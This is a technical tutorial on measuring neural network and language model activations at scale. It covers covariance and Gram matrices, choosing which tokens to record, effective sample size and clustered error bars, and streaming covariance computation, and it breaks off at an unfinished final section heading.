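# Analysing neural network representations at scale: from convolutional networks to language models with long token sequences

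## What is being analysed, in image networks and in language models

A neural network turns an input into an output through a chain of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and computes a new one. Representation analysis studies those intermediate numbers. The vector that a layer computes for one input is its *activation*, or hidden state, and the number of entries in it is the *width* $d$. Researchers run a trained network on many inputs and save the activations. They then use them to measure how similar two layers are or how many dimensions a layer uses, or to test whether a simple classifier can recover some property of the input.

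Many of the standard measures were developed for image networks, using thousands of images and one activation per image. A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation for every token at every layer. Some models released in 2026 accept a million tokens at once. The same formulas apply, but the table of activations they take as input is much larger, and its rows are no longer separate samples.

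### The activation matrix

The *activation matrix* $X$ is an $n \times d$ table with one activation per row, where $n$ is the *sample count*. Each row holds the whole layer's output for one sample, and each column holds one neuron's output across all samples. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) worked with the columns. A neuron's responses to every possible input can't be listed, so they defined a neuron as its responses over a finite dataset, and a layer as the subspace of $\mathbb{R}^n$ that its neurons' response vectors span. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) keeps this definition and justifies comparing whole layers on the grounds that neurons in one network have no natural counterparts in another. Any number computed from $X$ depends on the dataset as well as the network, so a different dataset can give a different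 number for the same layer.

Two square matrices summarise $X$. Subtract each column's mean first, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, do, and then form

$$C = \frac{1}{n-1}X^{\mathsf T}X \;\;(d \times d), \qquad K = XX^{\mathsf T} \;\;(n \times n).$$

$C$ is the *covariance matrix*, which gives for every pair of activation entries how they vary together. $K$ is the *Gram matrix*, which gives the inner product of every pair of samples, a measure of how alike the layer's activations for them are. More samples leave $C$ the same size, while $K$ grows with the square of $n$. For a second layer with activation matrix $Y$ on the same samples, Kornblith and colleagues use the identity

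$$\langle \mathrm{vec}(XX^{\mathsf T}),\, \mathrm{vec}(YY^{\mathsf T})\rangle = \lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2 .$$

The left side multiplies two $n \times n$ tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The right side adds up the squared entries of a single table whose size depends only on the two widths. Since the two sides are equal, a researcher can compute whichever uses smaller tables. At the scale of language models, this choice determines whether some measures are feasible.

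The *singular value decomposition* writes the centred matrix as $X = USV^{\mathsf T}$, where $U$ and $V$ have orthogonal columns of length one, and $S$ is diagonal with the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. The columns of $V$ are the *principal components*. PC1 is the direction in activation space along which the samples vary most, PC2 is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to PC1, and so on. The variance along the $i$-th component is $s_i^2/(n-1)$. Each column of $U$ gives the samples' positions along one component, rescaled so that the column has length one. (Some papers, including *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020), use "principal component" for the columns of $U$.) Keeping only the first $k$ components gives the closest rank-$k$ approximation to $X$ in squared error.

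Such truncation often discards little useful information. Raghu and colleagues usually keep enough directions to account for 99% of the variance, because they consider many of the low-variance ones to be mostly noise. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, 25 directions that their method picked out gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 dimensions of a fully connected layer. The number of samples also limits how many dimensions can be found. The number of non-zero singular values cannot exceed $d$ or $n-1$, so 500 samples can reveal at most 499 dimensions in any layer.

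Two further tools work on the rows of $X$. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild an activation from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one recognisable feature of the input, which is often not true of single neurons. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a layer's activations to predict a property of the input. High accuracy means that the property can be read from that layer, but it doesn't show that the network uses it.

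### A choice that convolutional networks already posed

In a convolutional network, the analyst has to choose what counts as one sample. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position of an image and outputs a grid, with one number per filter, or *channel*, at each position. Take a layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid and run it on 10,000 images. The same 655 million numbers can form an $X$ with 10,000 rows of 65,536 features, if each image is a row, or 10.24 million rows of 64 features, if each grid position is a row.

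Raghu and colleagues used both layouts, depending on which layers they were comparing. To compare a layer with itself at another point in training, or with the same layer in a network trained from another random start, they treated each channel as one long vector over all positions and images, which is the 64-column table. Neurons at different grid positions respond to different patches of the image, and these patches match exactly in two copies of the same layer. The patches have no natural correspondence between two different layers, so for those comparisons the team flattened the grid and treated every channel at every position as a separate neuron.

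Flattening produces a very large covariance matrix, with 4.3 billion entries for 65,536 features. To reduce this, they applied a Fourier transform to each channel. They proved that this makes the matrix block-diagonal, with one 64 × 64 block per spatial frequency in this example, which leaves about 4.2 million entries that can be nonzero. The proof assumes that convolution and pooling layers wrap around at the image border and that the dataset contains every shifted copy of every image, although they found that natural images come close to the required symmetry. The attention layers of a language model do not satisfy the first assumption, so the method does not carry over to language models.

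Flattening also leaves fewer rows than features, which a faster algorithm cannot fix. Kornblith and colleagues proved that similarity measures that ignore invertible linear transformations of the activations fail in this case. One such measure is *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), which finds the most correlated linear combinations of two sets of activations. Once a layer has at least as many independent features as there are samples, its columns span the entire space available to those samples. Any other such layer spans the same space, so the measure has to give both the same score. They add that some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has images, so even the full training data would not be enough.

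### One vector per token, layer and document

Most current language models are *transformers*. The model assigns each token a vector of width $d$, and every layer then adds something to it. If $h_\ell[t]$ is the hidden state of token $t$ entering layer $\ell$, then

$$h_{\ell+1}[t] = h_\ell[t] + F_\ell\big(h_\ell[1], \dots, h_\ell[t]\big).$$

This running vector is the *residual stream*. The update $F_\ell$ depends on the earlier tokens because the layer's *attention* step brings in information from them. The *context length* $T$ is the number of tokens the model processes in one sequence, so one document gives $T$ vectors at each layer.

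Language models are easier to analyse than convolutional networks in one respect. Every layer has the same width, and token 300 at layer 5 is still token 300 at layer 20, so language models already have the correspondence between layers that Raghu and colleagues lacked. Two models that cut text into tokens differently do not have this correspondence with each other. The researcher still has to choose the rows, which can be one vector per document, such as the last token's or the average over all tokens, or one vector per token. Many studies pick a particular position. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses the encodings of the period at five depths from the first layer to the last.

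The running example is a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, the dimensions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. It processes 10,000 documents of 2,048 tokens each, for a total of 20.48 million tokens. The table compares one of its layers with the convolutional layer above.

| Data | One row per | $n$ | $d$ | Covariance entries | Gram entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer, 10,000 images | image | 10,000 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | 100 million |
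| Convolutional layer, 10,000 images | grid position | 10.24 million | 64 | 4,096 | 105 trillion |
| Language model layer, 10,000 documents | document | 10,000 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 100 million |
| Language model layer, 10,000 documents | token | 20.48 million | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 419 trillion |

The image layouts arrange the same numbers in different ways. In the language model, $d$ is 4,096 whether a researcher keeps every token or only one per document, so keeping one discards 2,047 of every 2,048 vectors. The exact equivalent of flattening would be to join all of a document's vectors into a single row, but that row would have 8.4 million features, and every document would need to be the same length.

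### Widths and context lengths in 2026

The running example is small by current standards, mostly because its documents are short. Researchers outside the company that developed a model can record its activations only if the model is open-weight, meaning its parameters are public. The dimensions of these models are also public. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and the model card of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, list them. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026), a paper on serving Google's Gemma 4 31B, gives that model's width and depth, and *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) gives its context length.

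| Model | Width $d$ | Layers | Context length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 43 | 1 million |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5,376 | 60 | 256K |
| A.X K2 | 7,168 | 61 | 128K, extended to 256K |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 61 | 1 million |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | 93 | 1,048,576 |

Context length has grown far faster than width. The seven models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* have widths from 1,600 (GPT-2-XL, 2019) to 5,376. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists windows of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2, 2,048 for GPT-3 (2020) and two million for Grok 4.20 (February 2026). From GPT-2-XL to Kimi K3, width grew about 4.5 times and the window 1,024 times. Even the locally deployable models in *You don't need long context* (2026) have windows of 200K to 256K tokens. A single document that fills Kimi K3's window gives 146 times as many rows (tokens) as columns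 (dimensions).

Measurements of language models' internal states have not kept up with the length of context windows. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, compared published diagnostics of attention and hidden states with the context lengths now available. The evidence they found for one prominent attention design stops at 128 thousand tokens. The Kimi K3 report covers a million tokens but gives benchmark scores instead of diagnostics. Their own experiments used models of about one million parameters, so they do not provide the missing measurements for full-scale models.

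The phrase "one vector per token" is also less precise for the newest architectures. DeepSeek-V4 carries four parallel copies of the residual stream, so the state between layers is a $4 \times d$ table. Before each layer, the model mixes the four rows into a single input of width $d$, using weights that depend on the current state. Afterwards, it distributes the layer's output over the four rows. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the full state has 28,672 numbers per token and the layer input has 7,168. An ordinary residual stream adds up all layer outputs with equal weight, but Kimi K3 uses "Attention Residuals" to retrieve representations selectively across depth (Kimi, 2026), connecting layers with learned weights (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). A study of either model that reports "the residual stream at layer 30" therefore has to specify which vector it recorded.

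### Four pressures

Four difficulties follow from these shapes: memory, too few samples for the width, dependence between tokens, and variance concentrated in a few directions.

Memory was already a concern with images. Nguyen and colleagues compared layers of wide and deep image networks with *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), a similarity score computed from two centred Gram matrices. Computing CKA directly requires keeping the activations for the entire dataset in memory, which they called challenging for such networks, so they averaged over batches of 256 images instead. In the running example, each of the 32 layers yields 84 billion numbers if the researcher keeps every token.

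Keeping only one vector per document instead creates a shortage of samples. With 10,000 documents and a width of 4,096, there are enough rows that the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues does not apply, but the covariance matrix still has 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. Many studies have fewer documents. With 2,000 labelled documents, $n$ falls below $d$, and with the full four-row state of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even 10,000 documents are too few.

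Keeping every token raises $n$ to 5,000 times $d$, but this overstates the amount of independent data, because the tokens of a document share a topic and an author, and the model computes each state partly from the states before it. Grid positions in an image have a milder form of the problem, because neighbouring positions respond to overlapping patches. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent samples that would give the same precision as the dependent ones. The standard error of an average over $n$ independent samples shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with 20.48 million independent tokens it would be 1/4,525 of the spread of a single sample. If all tokens of a document carried the same information, the effective sample size would be 10,000 and the error 1/100 of that spread. The actual error presumably lies between these two values, so an error bar based on the token count could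 be up to 45 times too narrow.

A similarity score computed over thousands of dimensions can mostly reflect just one of them, and more data does not fix this. Nguyen and colleagues trained residual networks of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10, and in the largest ones CKA showed long runs of consecutive layers as nearly identical. The first principal component accounted for most of the variance in those layers, and when the researchers removed it, the apparent similarity almost vanished. In language models, *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few entries and often at a few token positions, can produce the same effect. Its severity probably varies by model, since some developers now design against outliers. A.X K2, for example, has an extra gating step after normalisation for this purpose.

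## Choosing which tokens to record and counting independent samples

The choice of rows for $X$ determines what the result describes. The table lists the usual choices and the number of rows each gives for one layer in the running example.

| One row per | Rows | What it describes | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of a document | 10,000 | The state from which the model predicts the continuation | Anything the last state did not retain, and all structure among the tokens |
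| Mean over a document or span | 10,000 or more | How texts differ in overall content | Word order, and anything that concerns only a few tokens |
| Token | 20.48 million | Everything the layer computes on this text | Whether variation lies between documents or within them |
| Randomly drawn position | As many as the researcher draws | The same as every token, at lower cost | How a state develops from one token to the next |
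| Fixed position, such as token 512 | 10,000 | How documents differ after the same amount of context | Every effect of position |

The last token suits questions about a model's answer, because the model computes the answer from that token's state. In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, Janapati and Ji (2024) compared fine-tuning with giving a model examples in its prompt. They recorded the last token's state at every layer for 5,000 prompts per dataset, a number they chose to keep their dimension estimate stable. In a chat model, the last token of the prompt is often a formatting marker, so every recorded state may come from the same token with different text before it.

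Pooling can add information as well as remove it. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, used GPT2-XL's activations to predict brain recordings and summed the token vectors of each sentence. In an untrained copy of the network, a nonlinearity in the first layer gives every token's vector a component with a positive mean. Its sum grows with the number of tokens, so the summed vector encodes sentence length even without training. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this growth, although the mean over a short sentence still varies more than the mean over a long one.

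Two choices of row can also give different trends on the same model. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the rows spread, as models were trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. When each row was one token of a single response, effective rank rose during training for a Qwen model and fell for a Llama model. When each row was the mean of all the tokens in a response, it tended to rise.

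### One prompt's tokens and many prompts' last tokens

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, took 2,244 texts from the Pile, a large text corpus, and cut each to 1,024 tokens. For each text, they estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of its token activations, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe the set on which the activations lie. This is typically around 10 for the tokens of one prompt, compared with around 40 in studies that collect last tokens across many prompts.

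Shuffling the tokens raised the dimension's peak in the early to middle layers when the dimension was measured within one prompt, but lowered the peak when it was measured across prompts. Cheng and colleagues had earlier found the drop across prompts, and Viswanathan and colleagues found it again when they took the last token of a 20-token passage from each of their 2,244 texts.

Their explanation is less convincing than the measurement. They attribute the higher dimension across prompts to weak overlap in meaning between the prompts, but they attribute the drop in dimension after shuffling to even weaker overlap, which by the same reasoning should have raised it.

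A standard decomposition at least shows why the figures can differ. The covariance of all tokens is the sum of two parts,

$$C = C_{\text{between}} + C_{\text{within}},$$

where $C_{\text{between}}$ is the covariance of the document means and $C_{\text{within}}$ is the average covariance of tokens around their own document's mean. The tokens of one prompt can only show variation within that prompt. Last tokens from many prompts mix variation between documents with variation at one particular position. Neither measurement is *the* dimension of the layer.

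### Matching rows between two tokenisers

Similarity measures assume that row $i$ of both representation matrices comes from the same input. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, point out that this assumption generally fails for language models, because tokenisers can split the same text differently and each model generates its own text. To compare 11 models with about 7 billion parameters each, they used fixed prompts and recorded only the final token's representation. They argue that this representation means something similar in every model because each model uses it to predict the next token.

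That rule gives one row per prompt, and the result depends heavily on the prompts. Klabunde and colleagues measured similarities between models on commonsense questions and again on programming tasks. The two sets of similarities had an average rank correlation of only 0.34.

Pooling by word gives more rows. Feghhi and colleagues summed the vectors of a multi-token word for one brain dataset and kept only the last token's vector for another. Summing is risky when comparing models, because a word that one model splits into four tokens and another into two produces sums of different sizes. Keeping the last token's vector avoids this problem, and only that vector depends on the whole word.

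Character offsets are more precise. Most tokenisers can report the character at which each token ends. Suppose one model splits "unbelievable results" after characters 2, 8, 12 and 20, and another after 5, 12 and 20. The researcher keeps the tokens that end at 12 and 20 in both models. In a model that reads left to right, a state depends only on the text so far, so tokens that end at the same character have had the same input text. The retained tokens are not a random sample, because matching offsets excludes places where the tokenisers disagree, and these are likely to be concentrated in rare words, numbers and code. In 2019, Liu and colleagues and Clark and colleagues proposed methods for aligning different tokenisations, which Klabunde and colleagues describe as finer-grained but more computationally demanding.

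### Padding, special tokens and the first position

Software usually processes documents in batches and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones until all have the same length. The model computes vectors at the padding positions too. If documents average 1,200 tokens and are padded to 2,048, 41% of the rows in the resulting table are padding. With padding on the right, the last index of a short document points to padding instead of its last token. With padding on the left, index 512 corresponds to different positions in documents of different lengths. Huang and colleagues therefore exclude padding when they compute effective rank.

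Many models also put a fixed marker at the start of every input. A model that reads left to right computes the first state from the first token alone, so the marker's state is identical in all 10,000 documents. These rows make up only 0.05% of the running example, but if the marker's activation is 100 times as long as an ordinary one, they add almost five times as much variance as all the other tokens combined. Cagnetta and Acevedo (*Deep Latents, Long Memory*, 2026) found the first token atypical in the models they studied and declined to interpret the part of their curves that depended on it.

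Researchers should therefore report whether they dropped padding, chat markers and the first position, and at which stage. They should also report whether several documents shared one sequence. Pipelines often pack short documents together to save computation. Unless the attention mask separates them, a document's states depend on the unrelated documents before it.

### Effective sample size

Take one number per token, such as the activation's position along some direction, and let its variance be $\sigma^2$. Suppose $g$ documents contribute $m$ tokens each, so that $n = gm$. Any two tokens of the same document have correlation $\rho$, and tokens of different documents are independent. The variance of a document's sum contains $m$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the document's mean, and averaging over $g$ independent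 documents divides it by $g$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{g\,m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent samples the variance would be $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The denominator is the *design effect*, a correction that *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) credits to the statistician Kish. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name, collected 20 responses per prompt. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the design effect was 5.90 and the 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

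Documents have far more tokens than a prompt has responses, so small correlations have a much larger effect. For the 20.48 million tokens of the running example:

| $\rho$ | Design effect | $n_{\text{eff}}$ | Factor by which a naive error bar is too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20.48 million | 1 |
| 0.01 | 21.5 | 954,000 | 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 103 | 198,000 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 410 | 50,000 | 20 |
| 1 | 2,048 | 10,000 | 45 |

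The formula is exact only for the variance of a mean. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes inserting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into a different formula as a first-order heuristic. A covariance matrix averages products of activation entries, and these products have their own correlation. If normally distributed values have correlation $\rho$, their squares have correlation $\rho^2$. The effective sample size for a variance would then be about 3.3 million at $\rho = 0.05$ and 247,000 at $\rho = 0.2$. Activations are often far from normal, so these figures are only rough guides.

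There is also no single $\rho$ for a layer. Along a unit direction $v$, it is approximately the share of variance that lies between documents,

$$\rho_v \approx \frac{v^{\mathsf T}C_{\text{between}}\,v}{v^{\mathsf T}C\,v}.$$

$\rho_v$ is close to 1 for a direction that encodes the language of the text and close to 0 for one that marks commas. The same activation matrix can therefore contain millions of effective samples for the comma direction but barely more than the number of documents for the language direction.

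### Measured correlation within documents

Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how the correlation between two tokens' states depends on how far apart the tokens are. They took 500 text samples of equal length and clipped each sample's activations to their 5th and 95th percentiles to limit the influence of very large entries. They then subtracted the average activation at each position and computed the normalised dot product between the last token's state and the state $\tau$ tokens earlier. Averaging over samples gives a curve $c(\tau)$ for each layer, and directions with more variance contribute more to it. They studied five models, from Pythia-160M to Gemma 2 9B, on the Pile and WikiText.

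If the correlation depends only on distance, the design effect becomes

$$1 + 2\sum_{\tau=1}^{m-1}\Bigl(1-\frac{\tau}{m}\Bigr)c(\tau).$$

If $c(\tau)$ soon falls to zero, the design effect levels off as documents get longer, and additional tokens keep adding information. If $c(\tau)$ settles at a positive value, the design effect grows in proportion to $m$, as it does with a constant $\rho$. The measured correlation decays within a few tokens in the shallowest layers. In the deepest layers, it settles on a plateau that spans the whole context, because all tokens of a sample share an offset. The same documents therefore contain more effective samples in early layers than in late ones, so a plot of some measure against depth should not have the same error bars at every layer.

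Subtracting each sample's mean activation removed the plateau. This is reasonable when studying variation within documents, but it would also remove much of what distinguishes one document from another. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that the mean may carry information relevant to the whole text.

They also used sparse autoencoders to test whether particular features account for the correlation, looking at long runs of tokens on which a feature stayed active. In Qwen3-8B on the Pile, removing three persistent features lowered the correlation within these runs by 20.3%. Removing a feature that was active at the start of the run but did not persist lowered it by 0.2%. The corresponding reductions in Gemma 2 9B were 6.2% and less than 0.05%. These results support treating $\rho$ as a property of a direction.

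Attention, as well as shared topic, can make token states dependent. In a small transformer with random weights, the correlation was positive and did not depend on distance, and it rose from 0.013 after the first layer to 0.066 after the fourth. Before training, attention gives all earlier tokens almost equal weight, so every state receives nearly the same average of the text. Training removed nearly all of the correlation from this source. The model read synthetic sequences of only 32 tokens, so these values should not be applied to real documents.

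The values 0.05 and 0.2 in the running example are also illustrations. A researcher can estimate the design effect directly by multiplying $m$ by the variance of the document means and dividing by the variance of single tokens.

### More documents before more tokens

As $m$ grows, the effective sample size of one document rises toward an upper limit of $1/\rho$. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit for people's votes on model outputs. At $\rho = 0.05$, the limit is 20 independent samples per document. Nineteen tokens give 10, and all 2,048 give 19.8. A million-token context would also give about 20 if $\rho$ stayed at 0.05 throughout.

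The next table shows the effective sample size when there is room to store about a million vectors per layer.

| Documents | Tokens from each | $n_{\text{eff}}$ at $\rho = 0.05$ | $n_{\text{eff}}$ at $\rho = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 488 | 2,048 | 9,700 | 2,400 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 168,000 | 48,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 690,000 | 357,000 |

Recording 100 tokens from each document in the running example gives 85% of the effective sample size of the full set with 5% of the storage. It saves little computation, because the model still has to process all the text before each sampled token. The sampled positions should be spread over the document, because neighbouring tokens are also correlated at short range.

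Large differences in document length also reduce the effective sample size. When every token has equal weight, the $m$ in the design effect becomes $\sum_j m_j^2 / \sum_j m_j$, where $m_j$ is the length of document $j$, and the longest documents dominate this ratio. For example, 9,990 documents of 1,000 tokens with a constant $\rho$ of 0.05 give an effective sample size of 196,000. Adding ten documents of a million tokens each doubles the data but reduces the effective sample size to about 800, because those ten documents now supply half of the tokens in the average. Capping the number of tokens per document prevents this.

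### Splitting, bootstrapping and permuting by document

Splitting tokens randomly between training and test data puts every document in both. Suppose we label each of 2,000 documents by coin toss and train a linear probe to predict the label from single tokens. The labels are unrelated to the text, so accuracy on new documents is 50%. With an 80/20 split by token, each 2,048-token document contributes about 1,638 tokens to the training data and 410 to the test data, and about 96% of test tokens have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data.

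The probe can now exploit the offset that a document's tokens share. It adds up the offsets of the documents labelled heads and subtracts those labelled tails. Scale the activations to a total variance of 1, and suppose that offsets and token-level variation both spread evenly over $d$ dimensions. For a test token, the probe's output then has mean $+\rho$ or $-\rho$, depending on the document's label, and variance of about $g\rho/d$. The expected accuracy is

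$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\rho d/g}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With $d = 4{,}096$ and 2,000 documents, accuracy on the coin tosses is 63% at $\rho = 0.05$ and 74% at $\rho = 0.2$. With 200 documents it is 84% and 98%. Real activations do not spread evenly, so the actual figures will differ, but all of the apparent skill comes from recognising documents.

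Feghhi and colleagues found this problem in published studies that predicted brain scans of people reading short passages and assigned sentences to training and test data at random. They built features that marked only which passage a sentence came from and which sentences were close together. With the random split, these features predicted the scans better than GPT2-XL did and accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. Keeping passages whole also reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. Intermediate layers went from worst to best, and layer scores under the two splits had a correlation of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Part of the dependence between samples came from the brain signal, so the size of the effect may differ for probes, but splitting a passage between training and test data leaks information in the same way.

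If there are only a few long texts, the next best option is to split each into contiguous blocks. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for similar brain-prediction studies, found that contiguous blocks reduced the inflated scores produced by shuffled splits, and that discarding samples near the boundaries helped further. Blocks reduce the problem of short-range correlation but don't remove an offset shared across a whole document. Preparatory steps can also leak information between splits, and *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) fits principal components and chooses penalties on training data only. When prompts share a template, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes for many benchmarks, even splitting by document is not enough, and all prompts from the same template family belong on one side of the split.

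For error bars, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a clustered standard error that does not require a constant $\rho$. For large samples it amounts to

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{g}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{m_j}(x_{ij}-\bar x)\Bigr)^2,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value for token $i$ of document $j$. The deviations are first added up within each document and only then squared, so deviations that point the same way reinforce each other. With few documents, the reference distribution matters as well. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated texts nested within people and found that accurate intervals needed both the effective sample size and the appropriate degrees of freedom.

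Similarity scores and dimension estimates have no such simple formula, but a researcher can bootstrap them. A *cluster bootstrap* draws whole documents with replacement, recomputes the measure and repeats this many times. A *hierarchical bootstrap* also redraws the tokens within each document. Anglin found the hierarchical version more accurate when each person contributed a moderate number of texts, but too conservative when each contributed only a few. In the running example with $\rho = 0.05$, redrawing tokens adds only about 1% to the variance of the mean, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from which documents are in the sample. Either bootstrap can distort measures that depend on nearest neighbours, because drawing with replacement creates exact duplicates of rows. For these measures, repeatedly drawing subsets of documents without replacement is safer.

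Permutation tests compare a score with its values on shuffled data. They should likewise shuffle documents as whole units, because shuffling single tokens destroys the dependence between tokens in the same document, which the test has to account for.

Clustering usually makes estimates less precise, but comparisons on shared documents are an exception. *Who Gets Named* gave every model the same prompts, so differences between prompts cancelled and the clustering made comparisons between models more precise. The same applies when comparing two layers or two models on the same documents. The researcher should compute the difference for each document, then estimate the standard error from the spread of those differences.

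## Summarising activations that are too large to store

In the running example, one layer produces 20.48 million activation vectors of 4,096 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, these take up 168 GB, and the vectors from all 32 layers take up 5.4 TB. One document that fills Kimi K3's context window produces 15 GB per layer, or 1.4 TB over 93 layers. A research group can buy enough disk for this, but every later analysis has to read all the stored data.

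The two square matrices differ far more in size. At 32 bits per entry, the Gram matrix of one layer would take about 1.7 PB, while the covariance matrix would take 67 MB. A method is therefore practical on the full data only if it can run on $d \times d$ matrices. PCA and least-squares regression can do this, as can CCA and the standard linear form of CKA once they are rewritten in terms of $X^{\mathsf T}X$, $Y^{\mathsf T}Y$ and $Y^{\mathsf T}X$.

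Methods that compare samples in pairs, such as nearest neighbours, distance matrices and similarity measures with a nonlinear kernel, mostly cannot be rewritten this way. They have to run on a subsample, and a Gram matrix for just 100,000 tokens takes up 40 GB.

### The mean and covariance in one pass

A researcher can compute the covariance without keeping any activations. The program processes the tokens in batches and keeps three running totals for the set $A$ of tokens it has seen: the count $n_A$, the mean $\mu_A$ and the scatter matrix

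$$M_A = \sum_{i \in A} (x_i - \mu_A)(x_i - \mu_A)^{\mathsf T}.$$

For each new batch $B$ it computes the same three quantities and merges them. With $n = n_A + n_B$ and $\delta = \mu_B - \mu_A$,

$$\mu = \mu_A + \frac{n_B}{n}\,\delta, \qquad M = M_A + M_B + \frac{n_A n_B}{n}\,\delta\delta^{\mathsf T}.$$

In *Numerically Stable, Scalable Formulas for Parallel and Online Computation*, Pébay, Terriberry and colleagues derive this rule for any pair of variables, and the matrix version applies it to all pairs at once. The last term is needed because $M_A$ and $M_B$ use deviations from different means. Re-centring both on the joint mean adds $n_A (n_B/n)^2\,\delta\delta^{\mathsf T}$ for the first set and $n_B (n_A/n)^2\,\delta\delta^{\mathsf T}$ for the second, which sum to that term. After the last batch, the covariance is $C = M/(n-1)$.

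The rule works for $A$ and $B$ of any size, so it can also merge results from different machines. Each machine processes its own documents, then sends one count, one mean and one scatter matrix per layer. Schubert and Gertz (2018) point out in *Numerically Stable Parallel Computation of (Co-)Variance* that this takes little communication compared with sending the data.

Merging also makes the cluster bootstrap from the previous section practical. Storing a separate scatter matrix for every document would take 671 GB per layer, four times as much as the activations. But a researcher can divide the 10,000 documents into 20 groups and keep one set of totals per group, which takes 1.3 GB per layer. Merging these totals in different combinations, for example leaving out one group at a time, gives an error bar for any measure computed from the covariance.

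Updating one scatter matrix takes $d^2$, or 16.8 million, multiplications per token. For 32 layers that is 537 million, about 7% of the roughly 8 billion that an 8-billion-parameter model already performs per token. Comparing layers takes more computation and memory. $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ cannot be calculated from the two layers' own covariances, so the program has to accumulate it while both layers' activations for the same tokens are in memory. Storing these matrices for all 496 pairs of layers takes 33 GB, and updating them takes about as much arithmetic as running the model.

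### Rounding errors, and PCA from the totals

Many textbooks give a shorter one-pass formula, which computes the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. It is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail badly on a computer. Take an activation entry with mean 100 and standard deviation 1. Its mean square is 10,001, so an error of one part in 10,000 in that average is about as large as the variance. Pébay and colleagues give an example with only four numbers, all close to 1, in which the formula returns a negative variance even in 64-bit arithmetic. Schubert and Gertz found the formula in PostgreSQL 10.2 and in Apache Spark's machine learning library.

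Long sums can also stop growing. If a program adds up ones in 32-bit floating point, the total stops at 16,777,216, because adding 1 to that number no longer changes it. The running example has more tokens than that, at 20.48 million. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which many language models run, the total stops at 256. Pébay and colleagues note that adding one sample at a time to a large total affects only its last few digits, and that merging parts of similar size avoids this. One workable arrangement is to record activations at 16 bits, compute each batch's scatter matrix at 32 bits and keep the running totals at 64 bits. The 64-bit totals double the size of the table to 134 MB per layer.

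PCA needs nothing further. Substituting $X = USV^{\mathsf T}$ into the definition of the covariance gives

$$C = V\,\frac{S^2}{n-1}\,V^{\mathsf T},$$

so the eigenvectors of $C$ are the principal components and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. An ordinary computer can find the eigenvectors of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix directly. A true covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so any that appear show how large the rounding errors are, and positive eigenvalues of the same size are not trustworthy either.

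### What the totals do not preserve

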